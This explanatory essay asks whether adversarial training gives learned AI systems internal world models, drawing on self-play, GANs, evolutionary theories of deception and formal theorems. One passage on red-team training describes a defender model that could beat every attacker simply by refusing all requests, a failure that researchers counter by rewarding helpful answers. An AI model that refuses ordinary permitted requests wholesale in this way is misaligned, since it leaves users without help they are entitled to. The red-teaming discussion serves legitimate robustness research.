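# Whether adversarial training produces internal world models in learned AI systems

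## What adversarial training, world models and reactive policies are

In adversarial training, designers train an AI system while optimising a second process to make it fail. The second process may be a rival player in a game, a program that tampers with the system's inputs, or a model that writes prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. Developers have used the method to build game programs stronger than any human player and to harden image classifiers and chatbots against attack.

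It is much less clear what the training produces inside the system. It might produce a world model, which is internal information about the current situation and what each possible action would lead to. Or it might produce a reactive policy, a very large stock of good responses with no model behind them. Nobody can infer from a reactive system's good record how it will behave once its inputs stop resembling those it was trained on. A system that consults an accurate model can work out a response to a situation it has never encountered, and anyone who knows the model has some basis for predicting that response.

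### Forms of adversarial training

In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), derives the idea from the ordinary training loop. In that loop, an agent acts, its environment returns a new state and perhaps a reward, and the agent adjusts. In a two-player game, the environment is the opponent. If the opponent is a copy of the agent, the system produces its own training games, which get harder as the agent improves.

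The standard example is DeepMind's AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started from random play, with no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. Its neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v, from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). A separate procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses p and v to guide many simulated continuations and returns improved move probabilities, π. Once the game has ended with result z, training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a penalty on large weights. This moves v towards the actual result and p towards π. Within 24 hours AlphaZero was playing chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level, and it lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, a world-champion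 program.

Training on altered inputs is most familiar from image classifiers. Ordinary training looks for parameters that keep the classifier's error low on labelled pictures. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains how Aleksander Madry and colleagues changed the task so that the error must stay low even after an adversary adds to each picture the small disturbance that raises the error most. If L(θ, x + δ, y) is the error of a classifier with parameters θ on a picture x with label y and disturbance δ, the adversary picks the δ that maximises L, within a size limit, and the learner picks the θ that minimises the average of those maxima.

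The same scheme works for systems that act. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) pits turbine controllers against adversaries that corrupt their sensor readings. One controller did very well on clean readings, but its power output fell to about that of turbines with no steering in four of the adversarial cases.

A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before anyone else does. In red-team training, developers train a language model on prompts that people or programs wrote to make it misbehave. In *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacker is also a language model, and it trains alongside a varied set of defenders. The defenders improved fastest and ended up most robust when the attackers were learning too, rather than frozen.

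A defender can beat every attacker by refusing every request, which requires no understanding of the requests. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) prevents this by mixing harmless requests into the defender's training and rewarding helpful answers to them.

The same paper likens its attacker and defender to the two halves of a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One half, the generator, turns random noise into imitation data, such as pictures. The other half, a critic usually called the discriminator, receives real and generated samples and estimates the probability that each is real. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the simplest version, a zero-sum game in which the generator's loss is exactly the critic's gain. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the ideal end point,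 where generated data follow the same distribution as real data and the critic's output is always one half. However much the critic learned during training, its output at that point is the same as that of a program that always prints "one half" whatever its input. The usual guarantees of reaching this end point do not hold for real neural networks.

Adversarial training might produce a world model because any fixed set of reactions has gaps, and an optimised opponent keeps finding them. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) notes that agents in adversarial settings can win by finding situations that are unfamiliar to their competitor. The philosopher Kim Sterelny similarly hypothesises that animals came to represent the world because their environments deceive them. But a learner could also close each gap by adding another reaction, and the definition of adversarial training doesn't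 rule that out.

### Two senses of "world model"

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that the term covers video generators, learned simulators and sometimes even plain action policies. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) observes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how faithful its generated frames look, while a reinforcement-learning researcher asks whether it improves performance on a task, so their results cannot be compared.

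The most important distinction for judging what adversarial training produces is between a state representation and a transition model. A state representation is internal activity that encodes how the world is now, while a transition model is information about what would happen next after each possible action. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between "state" and "dynamics", where the dynamics are a function from the present state and an action to the next state.

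Some definitions of a world model require only a representation of the world's state, while others require information about how actions change that state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) says a network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps its internal activity onto a simplified description of the world. This definition explicitly does not require the network to be able to simulate the results of actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) does require information about those results. It defines a world model as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

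A chess position shows how a network could meet Li and colleagues' criterion for a world model without meeting Richens and colleagues' criterion. White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on b2 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn, and moving the rook to e8 is checkmate because Black's own pawns block the king's escape and no black piece can capture the rook or block the check.

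A network with a state representation encodes each of these facts in its internal activity. That is enough to find the mate if training has linked this sort of pattern (an open file, a boxed-in king, an undefended back rank) to this sort of move. The network does not need to encode the board as it would look after the rook moves to e8.

If a black bishop is added on a3, the rook move still gives check, but the bishop can block it by moving to f8. A network with only a state representation encodes the bishop's square but may still rate the rook move as mate if its training didn't cover distant bishops. A network that also has an accurate transition model finds the block if it applies the model to the rook move and then to Black's replies. One such position proves little, because a large enough set of learned patterns would cover this bishop too. Distinguishing the two networks requires testing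 them on many positions that the patterns don't cover.

AlphaZero has both components, but they are separate. Its network takes in the current position and returns ratings, while its search uses the rules of chess to generate the positions that would follow. AlphaZero as a whole therefore has a perfect transition model of chess, but programmers wrote that model, so it isn't evidence that the network learned one.

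The separation is less clear when part of the world is hidden, as in a card game. The agent can then hold at most a belief state, a probability distribution over the facts it cannot observe, given what it has seen. In the exact update Zhu describes, the agent applies a transition model to the old distribution to get a prediction, then corrects the prediction with the new observation using Bayes' rule. An agent that does this exactly needs a transition model even to estimate the current state. Real networks may approximate the result by cruder methods, so an accurate belief state suggests a transition model but does not prove there is one.

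### Reactive policies and model-free training

A policy determines an agent's actions from the information available to it. A reactive policy maps the current input to an action without keeping or consulting a model of the world. Such a policy can still behave perfectly if the task is small enough. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table indexed by move sequences could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe without error, and they see no use in saying that the table has a model of the game.

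The roboticist Rodney Brooks based a research programme on this idea in 1991. Richens and colleagues summarise his view as being that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from continuous loops of perception and action without explicit representations.

Much of the disagreement comes from an intermediate case. A network might receive only the list of moves in a chess game, work out from it where the pieces now stand, and then pick a move by pattern matching. It keeps a state, so it is not purely reactive, but it reacts to that state without looking ahead. It could also work out the position without replaying the game. To find what stands on f3, for example, it could look for the latest move that ended there and check that the piece has not since left or been captured, with exceptions for castling and the like. Whether such a network "has a world model"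 depends on which of the two definitions is used.

"Model-free" sounds like a synonym for "reactive", and is not one. Plaat uses the word to sort training methods. Model-based methods work from a model of the transition probabilities, which the designers supply or the system learns as a separate step. Model-free methods learn directly from experience which actions pay. Q-learning, a widely used model-free method, keeps a score Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and after each step updates it like this:

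Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, α sets the size of the adjustment, γ discounts future rewards, s′ is the state that actually followed, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. "Model-free" means only that the rule doesn't require the agent to predict s′. If a large neural network computes Q, the rule doesn't limit what the network may learn to encode in order to get the scores right. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) accordingly distinguishes explicit world models, which a user can query for simulated futures, from implicit ones, which are predictive structure within a policy that shapes behaviour but can't be queried as a simulator.

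In at least one well-documented case, a model-free agent learned more than reactions. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. They could tell from the agent's internal activity which routes it was going to push the boxes along. When they altered that activity, the agent's moves changed to match. The agent had been trained without a model of the puzzle or any instruction to plan.

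### Three questions to keep apart

The claim that adversarial training produces world models has three parts: the system contains a world model, the system uses it, and the adversary caused it to form. Researchers often present evidence for one part as if it settled the others.

Researchers usually look for a world model with probes, small classifiers trained to read a chosen fact from a network's internal activity. AlphaZero's network receives the board as its input, so a probe that finds the pieces inside it has found little more than the input. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read the same facts straight from the input. A network that receives only a list of moves is a much better test case.

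A network can also contain a model without using it. Li and colleagues describe a schematic case in which one part of the internal activity encodes the world and the later layers use only the other part. To test whether a network uses its model, researchers run interventions, in which they change the internal activity and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. Li and colleagues think it possible that many networks combine a partial world model with assorted rules of thumb, in which case the model would explain only some of the behaviour.

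Whether the adversary caused the world model to form is the question that the evidence addresses least often. A network trained by self-play may contain and use a model for reasons unrelated to having an opponent, because self-play also provides a lot of practice suited to the network's skill. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, according to Plaat, and the difficulty rose with its skill. That practice might build a model even if nothing in it was trying to win. The Sokoban agent learned to plan without an opponent. Showing that the adversary was the cause requires comparing the self-play network with a similar one that had no adversary but had just as much practice, as varied and as well matched to its skill.

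## The argument that deception and competition made representation worth having

Philosophers of biology face a similar question about why some animals represent their surroundings. Browne notes in *The Evolution of the Human Mind* that nearly every species that has ever lived was well adapted without being highly intelligent. An explanation therefore has to identify a problem that simple reactions handle badly. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), Sterelny proposes that deception is such a problem. Predators, prey, parasites and rivals all gain by misleading an animal, and an animal that reacts to single signals is easy to mislead.

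Sterelny was developing the environmental complexity thesis, which Peter Godfrey-Smith, another philosopher, published in 1996. It holds that the function of cognition is to let an animal deal with complexity in its environment. Complexity here means variety. If food and danger always looked the same and always called for the same response, an animal would not need cognition. The environment doesn't have to be hostile for the thesis to apply, since weather and terrain vary too. A reviewer in Times Higher Education complained that Godfrey-Smith had neglected the view that primate brains evolved to handle social life. Sterelny's version gives other living things a much larger role.

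### From one cue to a decoupled representation

Sterelny starts with what he calls a detection system, which ties one cue to one response. Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, cites Sterelny's example of a cockroach that runs when its hair cells register a gust of air, like the one a striking toad makes. In an example from Browne, some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest whenever they detect oleic acid, which decaying ants give off. These are purely reactive policies, and they take few resources to build and run.

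Whether a detection system is good enough depends on how reliably its cue indicates the thing that matters. Sterelny calls an environment informationally transparent if the match between the two is simple and reliable. In a translucent environment, different things can produce the same cue, or the same thing can produce different cues. An environment is hostile if other organisms have made it translucent for their own benefit. Some predators produce the flash sequence that fireflies use to find mates, then eat the fireflies that come. Ants attack intruders that lack the right chemical signals, so parasitic beetles copy those signals and the gestures that prompt ants to feed them.

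As Spurrett explains, Sterelny predicts that selection will favour certain elaborations of the detection system if the benefits of better control outweigh the drawbacks and the means are available. Sterelny therefore does not predict that every deceived animal will become cleverer.

One elaboration, on the input side, is robust tracking, in which the animal uses several cues to follow a single feature of the world. Cuckoos lay their eggs in reed warblers' nests, and a warbler deciding whether to reject an egg draws on the egg's size, colour, shape and time of appearance, and on whether a cuckoo has been near the nest. The warbler can still detect a cuckoo's egg of the right colour if it appears at the wrong time.

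On the output side, the elaboration is response breadth, which means that registering one thing can lead to several behaviours. An animal that notices a predator might flee, approach it, or carry on more vigilantly, depending on its own condition. Robust tracking and response breadth together give a decoupled representation, an internal state that tracks the world without being dedicated to controlling any particular behaviour. Sterelny considers such states similar enough to beliefs to justify the comparison. In AI terms, a decoupled representation is a state representation that many different decisions can use.

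Sterelny connects the two elaborations through the consequences of mistakes, in a conjecture that Autzen (2017) examines in *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution*. A state that drives only one behaviour can be biased towards the less harmful error. A jumpy detector suits a cockroach because running from a draught does it little harm, while ignoring a toad may kill it. Once the same state also informs decisions about where to feed or nest, a false alarm that did little harm for one purpose may be more harmful for another. Sterelny therefore expects selection to favour accuracy over bias as representations become decoupled. A philosophy blog post, *Decoupled Representation* (2005), concludes that a single cue could in principle feed a decoupled representation, but that this combination is unlikely to evolve because one cue is too unreliable for a state with so many uses.

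### What mimics do and do not explain

A simplified version of the firefly's problem, with invented numbers, makes it possible to check how much of this sequence deception can account for. Suppose that approaching a real mate gains a male 1, that approaching a mimic costs him 9, and that a fraction m of the flashes come from mimics. If he approaches every flash, his average gain is

(1 − m) − 9m = 1 − 10m

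This is positive only while m is below 0.1. Beyond that point he would do better to ignore flashes altogether.

Now give him a second cue, such as scent, that 90% of mates and 10% of mimics pass. If he approaches only when both cues are right, his average gain is

0.9(1 − m) − 0.1 × 9m = 0.9 − 1.8m

which stays positive until m reaches 0.5. Even if the extra detector costs nothing to run, the second cue makes him pass up a tenth of real mates, so it beats the single cue only once m exceeds about 0.012. A third cue with the same pass rates, independent of the second, gives 0.81 − 0.9m. It improves on two cues once m exceeds 0.1, and pays until m reaches 0.9.

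| Share of mimics (m) | Average gain with one cue | With two cues | With three cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 0.20 | −1.00 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 0.60 | −5.00 | −0.18 | 0.27 |

More deception makes more cues worth having, as Sterelny's case for robust tracking requires. But the mimics can adapt too. If they pass the scent test as often as real mates do, the gain from two cues becomes 0.9 − 9m, and the male is back to a limit of m = 0.1. He then needs a new cue, and if the mimics keep improving, he could need any number of new cues in succession.

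He never needs a decoupled representation in this race. All his cues feed one decision, whether to approach, and a chain of detectors that can each veto the approach would be enough to make that decision.

A decoupled representation becomes worth having when several behaviours use the same information. Suppose that tracking predators accurately requires t units of resources, that n behaviours depend on it, and that connecting one shared state to all of them requires s units. Separate trackers require nt and a shared one requires t + s, so sharing uses fewer resources when (n − 1)t > s. Deception raises t because each tracker needs more cues, and a higher t favours sharing. But if n = 1, the left side is zero, so sharing saves nothing however much deception raises t.

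The same applies to adversarial training. An image classifier trained against altered pictures resembles the firefly, since it has only one decision to get right. A chess player uses the position of a single bishop in many decisions, so it gains much more from encoding that position once.

### Social life as the source of the pressure

Several theorists have suggested that intelligence evolved because social animals have many uses for facts about one another. *The social function of intellect* (Humphrey, 1976) opens with a story about Henry Ford, who supposedly had scrapyards surveyed for Model T parts that never failed. When he learned that the kingpins outlasted the cars, he had them made to a lower standard. If natural selection economises in the same way, it will not maintain intelligence that animals don't use, and Humphrey argued that primates use theirs for social life.

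Humphrey also distinguishes two grades of intelligence. Low-level intelligence means expecting something to happen because similar things have happened in similar circumstances, and he suspects it is widespread among animals. High-level or "creative" intelligence means inferring that something will happen because a new combination of events entails it. This is close to the difference between a large stock of learned reactions and a model that can handle an unfamiliar position.

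In *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988), the psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten proposed that competition drove the evolution of intelligence. As Browne describes the hypothesis, individuals keep finding better ways to cheat one another and to detect cheating, and this contest increases intelligence. This is the evolutionary proposal closest to self-play, because the opponents belong to the same species and improve together.

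Sterelny thinks the Machiavellian hypothesis leaves out too much. According to Browne, his account of human evolution gives cooperation at least as much weight as competition. People improve the information available to one another through teaching, tools and language, and adults arrange children's surroundings to help them learn. Deception also depends on signals usually being honest. A harmless moth benefits from looking like a poisonous one only if those colours usually do mean poison. The firefly example has the same limit, because if mimics become so common that males stop answering flashes, the mimics go hungry.

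Sterelny also applies the argument in reverse, to language. According to Stich (2004), in *Some Questions from the Not-So-Hostile World*, Sterelny separates understanding a sentence from deciding whether to believe it. Even a liar wants to be understood, so speaker and listener don't compete over grammar, and Sterelny thinks a narrow, specialised mechanism can handle it. Deception comes in when the listener decides whether to believe the sentence. Stich doubts Sterelny's assumption that understanding requires recognising what the speaker intends, because three-year-olds hold conversations even though they fail tests of whether they grasp that other people can have false beliefs.

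### Efficiency without an enemy, and intelligence without representation

The philosopher Armin Schulz's *The adaptive importance of cognitive efficiency* (2011) presents an alternative theory of why humans have beliefs and desires, based on efficiency and not dependent on deception. On this theory, a creature relying on reactions needs a separate rule for every combination of circumstances that calls for its own response. Suppose ten sights can each reveal a predator, and the best response depends on which of ten conditions the animal is in. Reactions alone would take 100 rules. An animal that first converts the sights into a single state, "predator", needs only 20 rules, ten to reach that state and ten to act on it.

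Representation saves more capacity as situations and uses become more varied, whether or not anything in the environment is deceptive. If Schulz is right, a network trained by self-play might develop a state representation because its game is large and its capacity is limited. Its opponent would then matter mainly because it produces varied positions.

In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected the premise these theories all share. He based his robots on what he called subsumption architectures. Spurrett describes these, roughly, as hierarchies of detection systems that operate without much representation. Some detectors can override others. The firefly's chain of vetoes is a small system of this kind, and a follower of Brooks could answer each new form of mimicry by adding another detector.

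Schulz's arithmetic suggests that a pure detection system becomes resource-intensive when the number of detectors and overrides grows with every combination of circumstances. Such a system also has trouble when the relevant fact is no longer in view, because it has stored nothing to react to. But Brooks's position is still a reason not to infer a complicated inner model from complicated behaviour alone. Seth's *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis* similarly treats the complexity of behaviour and the complexity of the mechanism behind it as different things to explain, since an environment may require complex behaviour without requiring a complex mechanism.

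### Objections to the idea of decoupling

Sterelny illustrates response breadth with vervet monkeys, which may hide, prepare to fight or merely become more alert when they recognise a martial eagle. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, discusses another reading, which Sterelny acknowledges in a footnote. The monkey may distinguish between an eagle far away, one at middle distance and one about to strike, and have a single response to each, in which case nothing has been decoupled. Sterelny answers that the representation of the eagle as such is still not tied to any one response.

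Papineau accepts the answer but proposes a better criterion, which is that a representation is decoupled if it leads to different actions when combined with different motivations. For example, an animal that sees a fruit tree moves into its shade when hot and climbs it when hungry. He cautions that even this may not show a decoupled representation, because the animal might be reacting to shadow in one case and fruit in the other. Frogs seem to react to separate cues in this way, with separate visual pathways for catching prey and avoiding obstacles.

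Decoupling could be much more common under Papineau's criterion than Sterelny supposes. Sterelny conjectures that it may have arisen only when great apes began to keep track of one another's minds. Papineau points out that a rat could learn to press a lever at the sound of a bell when hungry and pull a chain at the same sound when thirsty. Its representation of the bell would then meet the criterion. The criterion is hard to apply to self-play, which usually trains an agent towards the single goal of winning, so researchers have no change in motivation to study.

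Christensen (2010) goes further in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*. He argues that decoupled representation, as Sterelny defines it, fails to capture what is distinctive about beliefs, and that, properly understood, it occurs throughout the multicellular animals. If it is that common, a contest between clever rivals can hardly explain its origin. Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny in a thesis and denies that the account needs major revision. But he concedes that it gives few details of how simple control shades into complex control, and that the boundary between input and output is sometimes less distinct than the account implies. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, asks more generally whether the important inventions in cognition have any natural order, given that evolution branches.

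Some of this dispute is about what counts as a representation. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* contrasts "chauvinists", who require independence from a specific stimulus, with "liberals", who do not. For a liberal, the firefly's mate detector may already represent mates, and deception only improved that representation.

The same work distinguishes decoupled representations from what the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors calls detached ones, which stand for things that are neither present nor prompted by a recent situation. A representation can be decoupled without being detached. In chess, encoding the bishop now on a3 for use in many decisions requires only decoupling, but encoding the board as it would look three moves later requires detachment. Sterelny did not design his argument from deception to explain detachment.

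### A base-rate fallacy

Autzen tests Sterelny's conjecture about errors with a small mathematical model and finds a mistake in its general form. Sterelny holds that when a tracking state drives a single behaviour, selection can favour a mechanism that makes more errors, as long as those errors do little harm. Autzen takes this to mean that a mechanism with more false alarms can beat one with more misses if and only if misses do more harm than false alarms.

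Autzen compares two predator detectors. Detector A gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no predator, and misses 10% of the predators that are there. Detector B has these rates reversed. A correct response has a fitness value of 1, a false alarm 0.5 and a miss 0.1, so misses are the worse error. If a predator is present half the time, average fitness is 0.943 with A and 0.953 with B, so selection favours B, which misses fewer predators, as expected. If a predator is present only 1% of the time, the averages are 0.974 and 0.950, so selection favours A, even though the fitness values of each outcome are the same. The general claim fails because it ignores how common predators are, which is the base-rate fallacy. He shows that the claim holds if all states of the environment are equally likely.

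The firefly's case also depends on frequency. The loss from a mimic is 9 throughout, but the best number of cues still changes with m. The damage an adversary can do is therefore a poor guide to what a learner will learn from it, because how often the learner meets it also matters.

Autzen partly vindicates Sterelny on decoupled representations. If an accurate internal state makes the appropriate behaviour more likely, then reducing one kind of error without increasing the other raises fitness. But Autzen also finds that the pressure for accuracy weakens as the link between state and behaviour loosens. In the model's extreme case, every behaviour is equally likely whatever the state, and accuracy makes no difference to fitness. Decoupling alone therefore doesn't strengthen the pressure for an accurate picture of the world, which comes from the behaviours that use the picture.

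### Unclear signals without deception

Sterelny applies his argument to belief but not to desire. The parts of one body share an interest in its survival, so none benefits from deceiving the others, and he expects signals such as thirst to become clear and reliable. He thinks a fixed ranking of drives can then settle most conflicts between them, and cites Brooks with approval.

Spurrett objects that signals can be unclear without any deception. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. Salt receptors respond partly to how much sodium the body already contains, so their signal is ambiguous. Receptors for cold outnumber those for warmth by about eight to one on the nose and four to one on the cheeks, so the brain has to combine uneven evidence to judge temperature. Robust tracking would be useful in all these cases. Even if signals were perfectly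 clear, animals would still have decisions to make. A dehydrated animal, for example, can restore its water by drinking or by eating, which have different drawbacks and risks.

An adversary is an effective source of misleading signals, but noise, crude sensors and ordinary ambiguity can also make single cues fail. An AI system could encounter all three in training without an opponent, which weakens the claim that hostility is what makes representation worthwhile.

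Spurrett also separates desire from means-end reasoning, the ability to work out which actions would bring about a goal. He describes means-end reasoning as simulating transitions between states of the world and evaluating the results, which amounts to having a transition model and using it. He agrees with Sterelny that this ability is probably incomplete even in humans and marginal in other animals. So an animal might have all the belief-like states Sterelny describes and still have little ability to plan with them.

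Papineau thinks that most animals hold information about cause and effect, but in a form that limits its use. Rats stop pressing a lever if food arrives just as often without the press, so they are sensitive to whether pressing makes a difference. He suspects that this knowledge is only an inclination to press the lever when hungry. If so, it cannot guide any other behaviour. A Q-learning agent's score for an action has the same limitation, because a high score does not specify what the action would cause.

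## Theorems that derive a world model from competence

The evolutionary arguments give reasons why an internal model might be useful. Several researchers have tried to prove the stronger claim that nothing can do well at certain tasks without one. Their theorems don't require an opponent. If competence alone requires a model, then any training that produces enough competence of the right kind, adversarial or not, also produces a model.

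### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), by the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby. A regulator responds to the state of a system to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat keeps a room at one temperature while the weather changes. Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by entropy, −Σ p(z) log p(z), summed over the possible outcomes z. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcome becomes harder to predict.

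Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator that minimises the entropy of outcomes is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same response to the same state. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. Outcomes would be more predictable if it always chose the response whose outcome is already more common overall, so randomising never helps.

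Conant and Ashby called the resulting rule, which assigns a response to each state, a model of the system. Richens and colleagues object that this rule could assign the same response to every state. For example, a shutter that never opens keeps a room perfectly dark whatever the weather. It minimises entropy, so by the theorem's standard it is a model of the weather, even though it contains no information about it.

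John Wentworth proposed a repair in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). His regulator first observes X, which carries information about the system's state S, and stores a summary M. It is then given a goal and must act using only M and that goal. M is an information bottleneck because the regulator can't use any information from X that M leaves out.

If the possible goals are varied enough, any difference in the probabilities of S given X changes the best action for at least one goal. M therefore has to preserve all of those probabilities, and if it also stores as little as possible, it contains nothing else. This rules out the shutter, which serves only one goal. However, Wentworth derives a belief state, not a transition model.

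### Adapting to changed conditions

Whereas Wentworth's regulator must handle many goals, Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, keep the goal fixed and vary the environment. They describe an environment as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each variable's value given its direct causes. Each change is an intervention on this network, such as fixing a variable at one value, shifting it, or flipping it from true to false. In the idealised case, the agent knows which change has occurred before it decides.

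Suppose an agent forecasts storms from a barometer, and someone jams the needle at "low". Because the needle doesn't cause storms, its reading no longer helps predict them, and the agent should forecast storms at their usual frequency. If the needle did cause storms, the agent should forecast a storm. Both causal accounts can fit the past records equally well, so an agent that forecasts well after this change and all others like it must have information about causes that the records alone don't supply.

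Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments, if an agent decides optimally under every mixture of interventions on the environment's variables, its decisions determine the arrows and probabilities of the causal network for all the variables that influence its success. The exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as one in which a variable affects the spread of the agent's results but not their average. The proof varies the proportions of a mixture, for instance by jamming a gauge's needle on 30% of days, then 40%, and finds the proportion at which the agent's decision changes. The network can be worked out from these switching points. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the error in the recovered network grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing.

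The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, so it covers classifiers and forecasters but not game players. Richens and Everitt list adversarial robustness among the changes they can represent as interventions. However, the theorem requires good decisions under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables. An image classifier trained against altered pictures faces only small disturbances to the picture, so it can withstand them and still be far from meeting that requirement.

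### Reading a transition model off a policy

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents whose actions change the world. The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent must always observe the current state. The transition probabilities must stay fixed, and some sequence of actions must lead from any state to any other. Chess violates the last condition within a single game, because captured pieces don't come back. An opponent that keeps learning would violate the condition that the probabilities stay fixed.

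The agent chooses an action based on its history and a goal. A goal is a sequence of subgoals to reach now, next or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The theorem makes no other assumptions about the agent, including about its architecture or whether its training was model-free.

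The proof extracts a transition probability by offering the agent a series of either-or goals. Imagine a robot in front of a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. Its goal is to push the door 100 times, closing it again whenever it opens, and to satisfy one of two conditions:

- it turns left at the start, and the door opens at most k times;
- it turns right at the start, and the door opens more than k times.

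After the first turn, as long as the robot keeps returning to the door and pushing, its chance of success depends only on whether it chose the likelier condition. The chance of at most 29 openings is 0.46, and the chance of at most 30 is 0.55. An optimal robot therefore turns right for every k up to 29 and left from k = 30 onwards. Someone who offers it each value of k and looks only at its first turn can find where it switches and estimate the probability as (30 − ½)/100 = 0.295. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition model.

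The method works even when the robot is quite incompetent. If its failure rate is 0.5, the robot may choose the less likely condition if that condition is at least half as likely as the other. The switch must then come from k = 28 to k = 32, so the estimate still lies between 0.275 and 0.315.

For a true probability P and an estimate P̂, the general guarantee is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

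Here n is the depth of the goal, and N attempts at a transition require a depth of 2N + 1. For P = 0.5, the formula gives these limits on the error:

| Failure rate δ | n = 11 (5 attempts) | n = 101 (50 attempts) | n = 10,001 (5,000 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.99 | no information | no information | 0.07 |

An agent with a failure rate of 0.99 might succeed only a hundredth as often as the best possible agent. But if it can maintain that rate on goals that involve thousands of attempts, its choices let us estimate the probability as precisely as those of a much better agent on shorter goals.

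The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P = 0.01, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error could be as large as 0.015, which is more than the probability, so an agent could meet the theorem's standard and still treat the event as impossible.

The theorem also leaves out some knowledge about causes. If two features of a state always change together, the transition probabilities don't show which influences the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

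### Agents with only immediate goals

The formula gives no information when n = 1, so Richens and colleagues use a second theorem to examine whether agents that pursue only immediate results need a model. They prove that even if an agent is optimal for every goal it must reach directly after its first action, its choices do not constrain any individual transition probability.

To be optimal in this sense, the robot only needs to know which action is most likely to produce a given result. Suppose pushing the door opens it with probability 0.9 and pulling opens it with probability 0.2. The robot should push, but it should also push if the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, so we can't tell the two cases apart from its choice. The proof considers a more extreme case in which every action has the same effect, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

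The second theorem shows that agents with immediate goals can be perfect without a world model, though they may still have one. This matters for training that involves one decision at a time, such as classifying a picture, but less for chess, where the result of a move depends on many later moves. The first theorem, however, derives a model from competence at many goals, and self-play usually trains for one. A chess program trained only to win can't be given a choice between the goals of "at most k" and "more than k" occurrences of some event.

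### A test on small artificial worlds

Richens and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents on each amount of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and recovered transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals of depth 10, the average error was 0.171 for the agents with the least experience and 0.066 for those with the most. For the most experienced agents, the error fell to 0.032 at depth 100 but hardly fell at greater depths, because longer goals can't extract more accurate information than the agent has.

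Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption of a limited failure rate on all goals. The recovered models were still accurate when the average failure rate was low, which suggests that the result can hold under weaker assumptions.

But all of these agents were model-based. The recovery procedure had no access to their models, so the test shows that the procedure can recover an agent's model from its behaviour when it has one. It provides no evidence that a model-free agent acquires a model in practice.

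### Agents that randomise or cannot see everything

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random between actions. He has to assume a failure rate below one half, because a robot that tosses a coin to decide which way to turn satisfies its either-or goal half the time, whatever the door is like. Its failure rate on these goals is therefore at most one half, without any information about the door. Below that rate, a robot has to favour the likelier condition when the two probabilities differ enough, so its preferences still reveal the probability, though less precisely. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, Cifuentes's limit on the error is about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for a deterministic agent.

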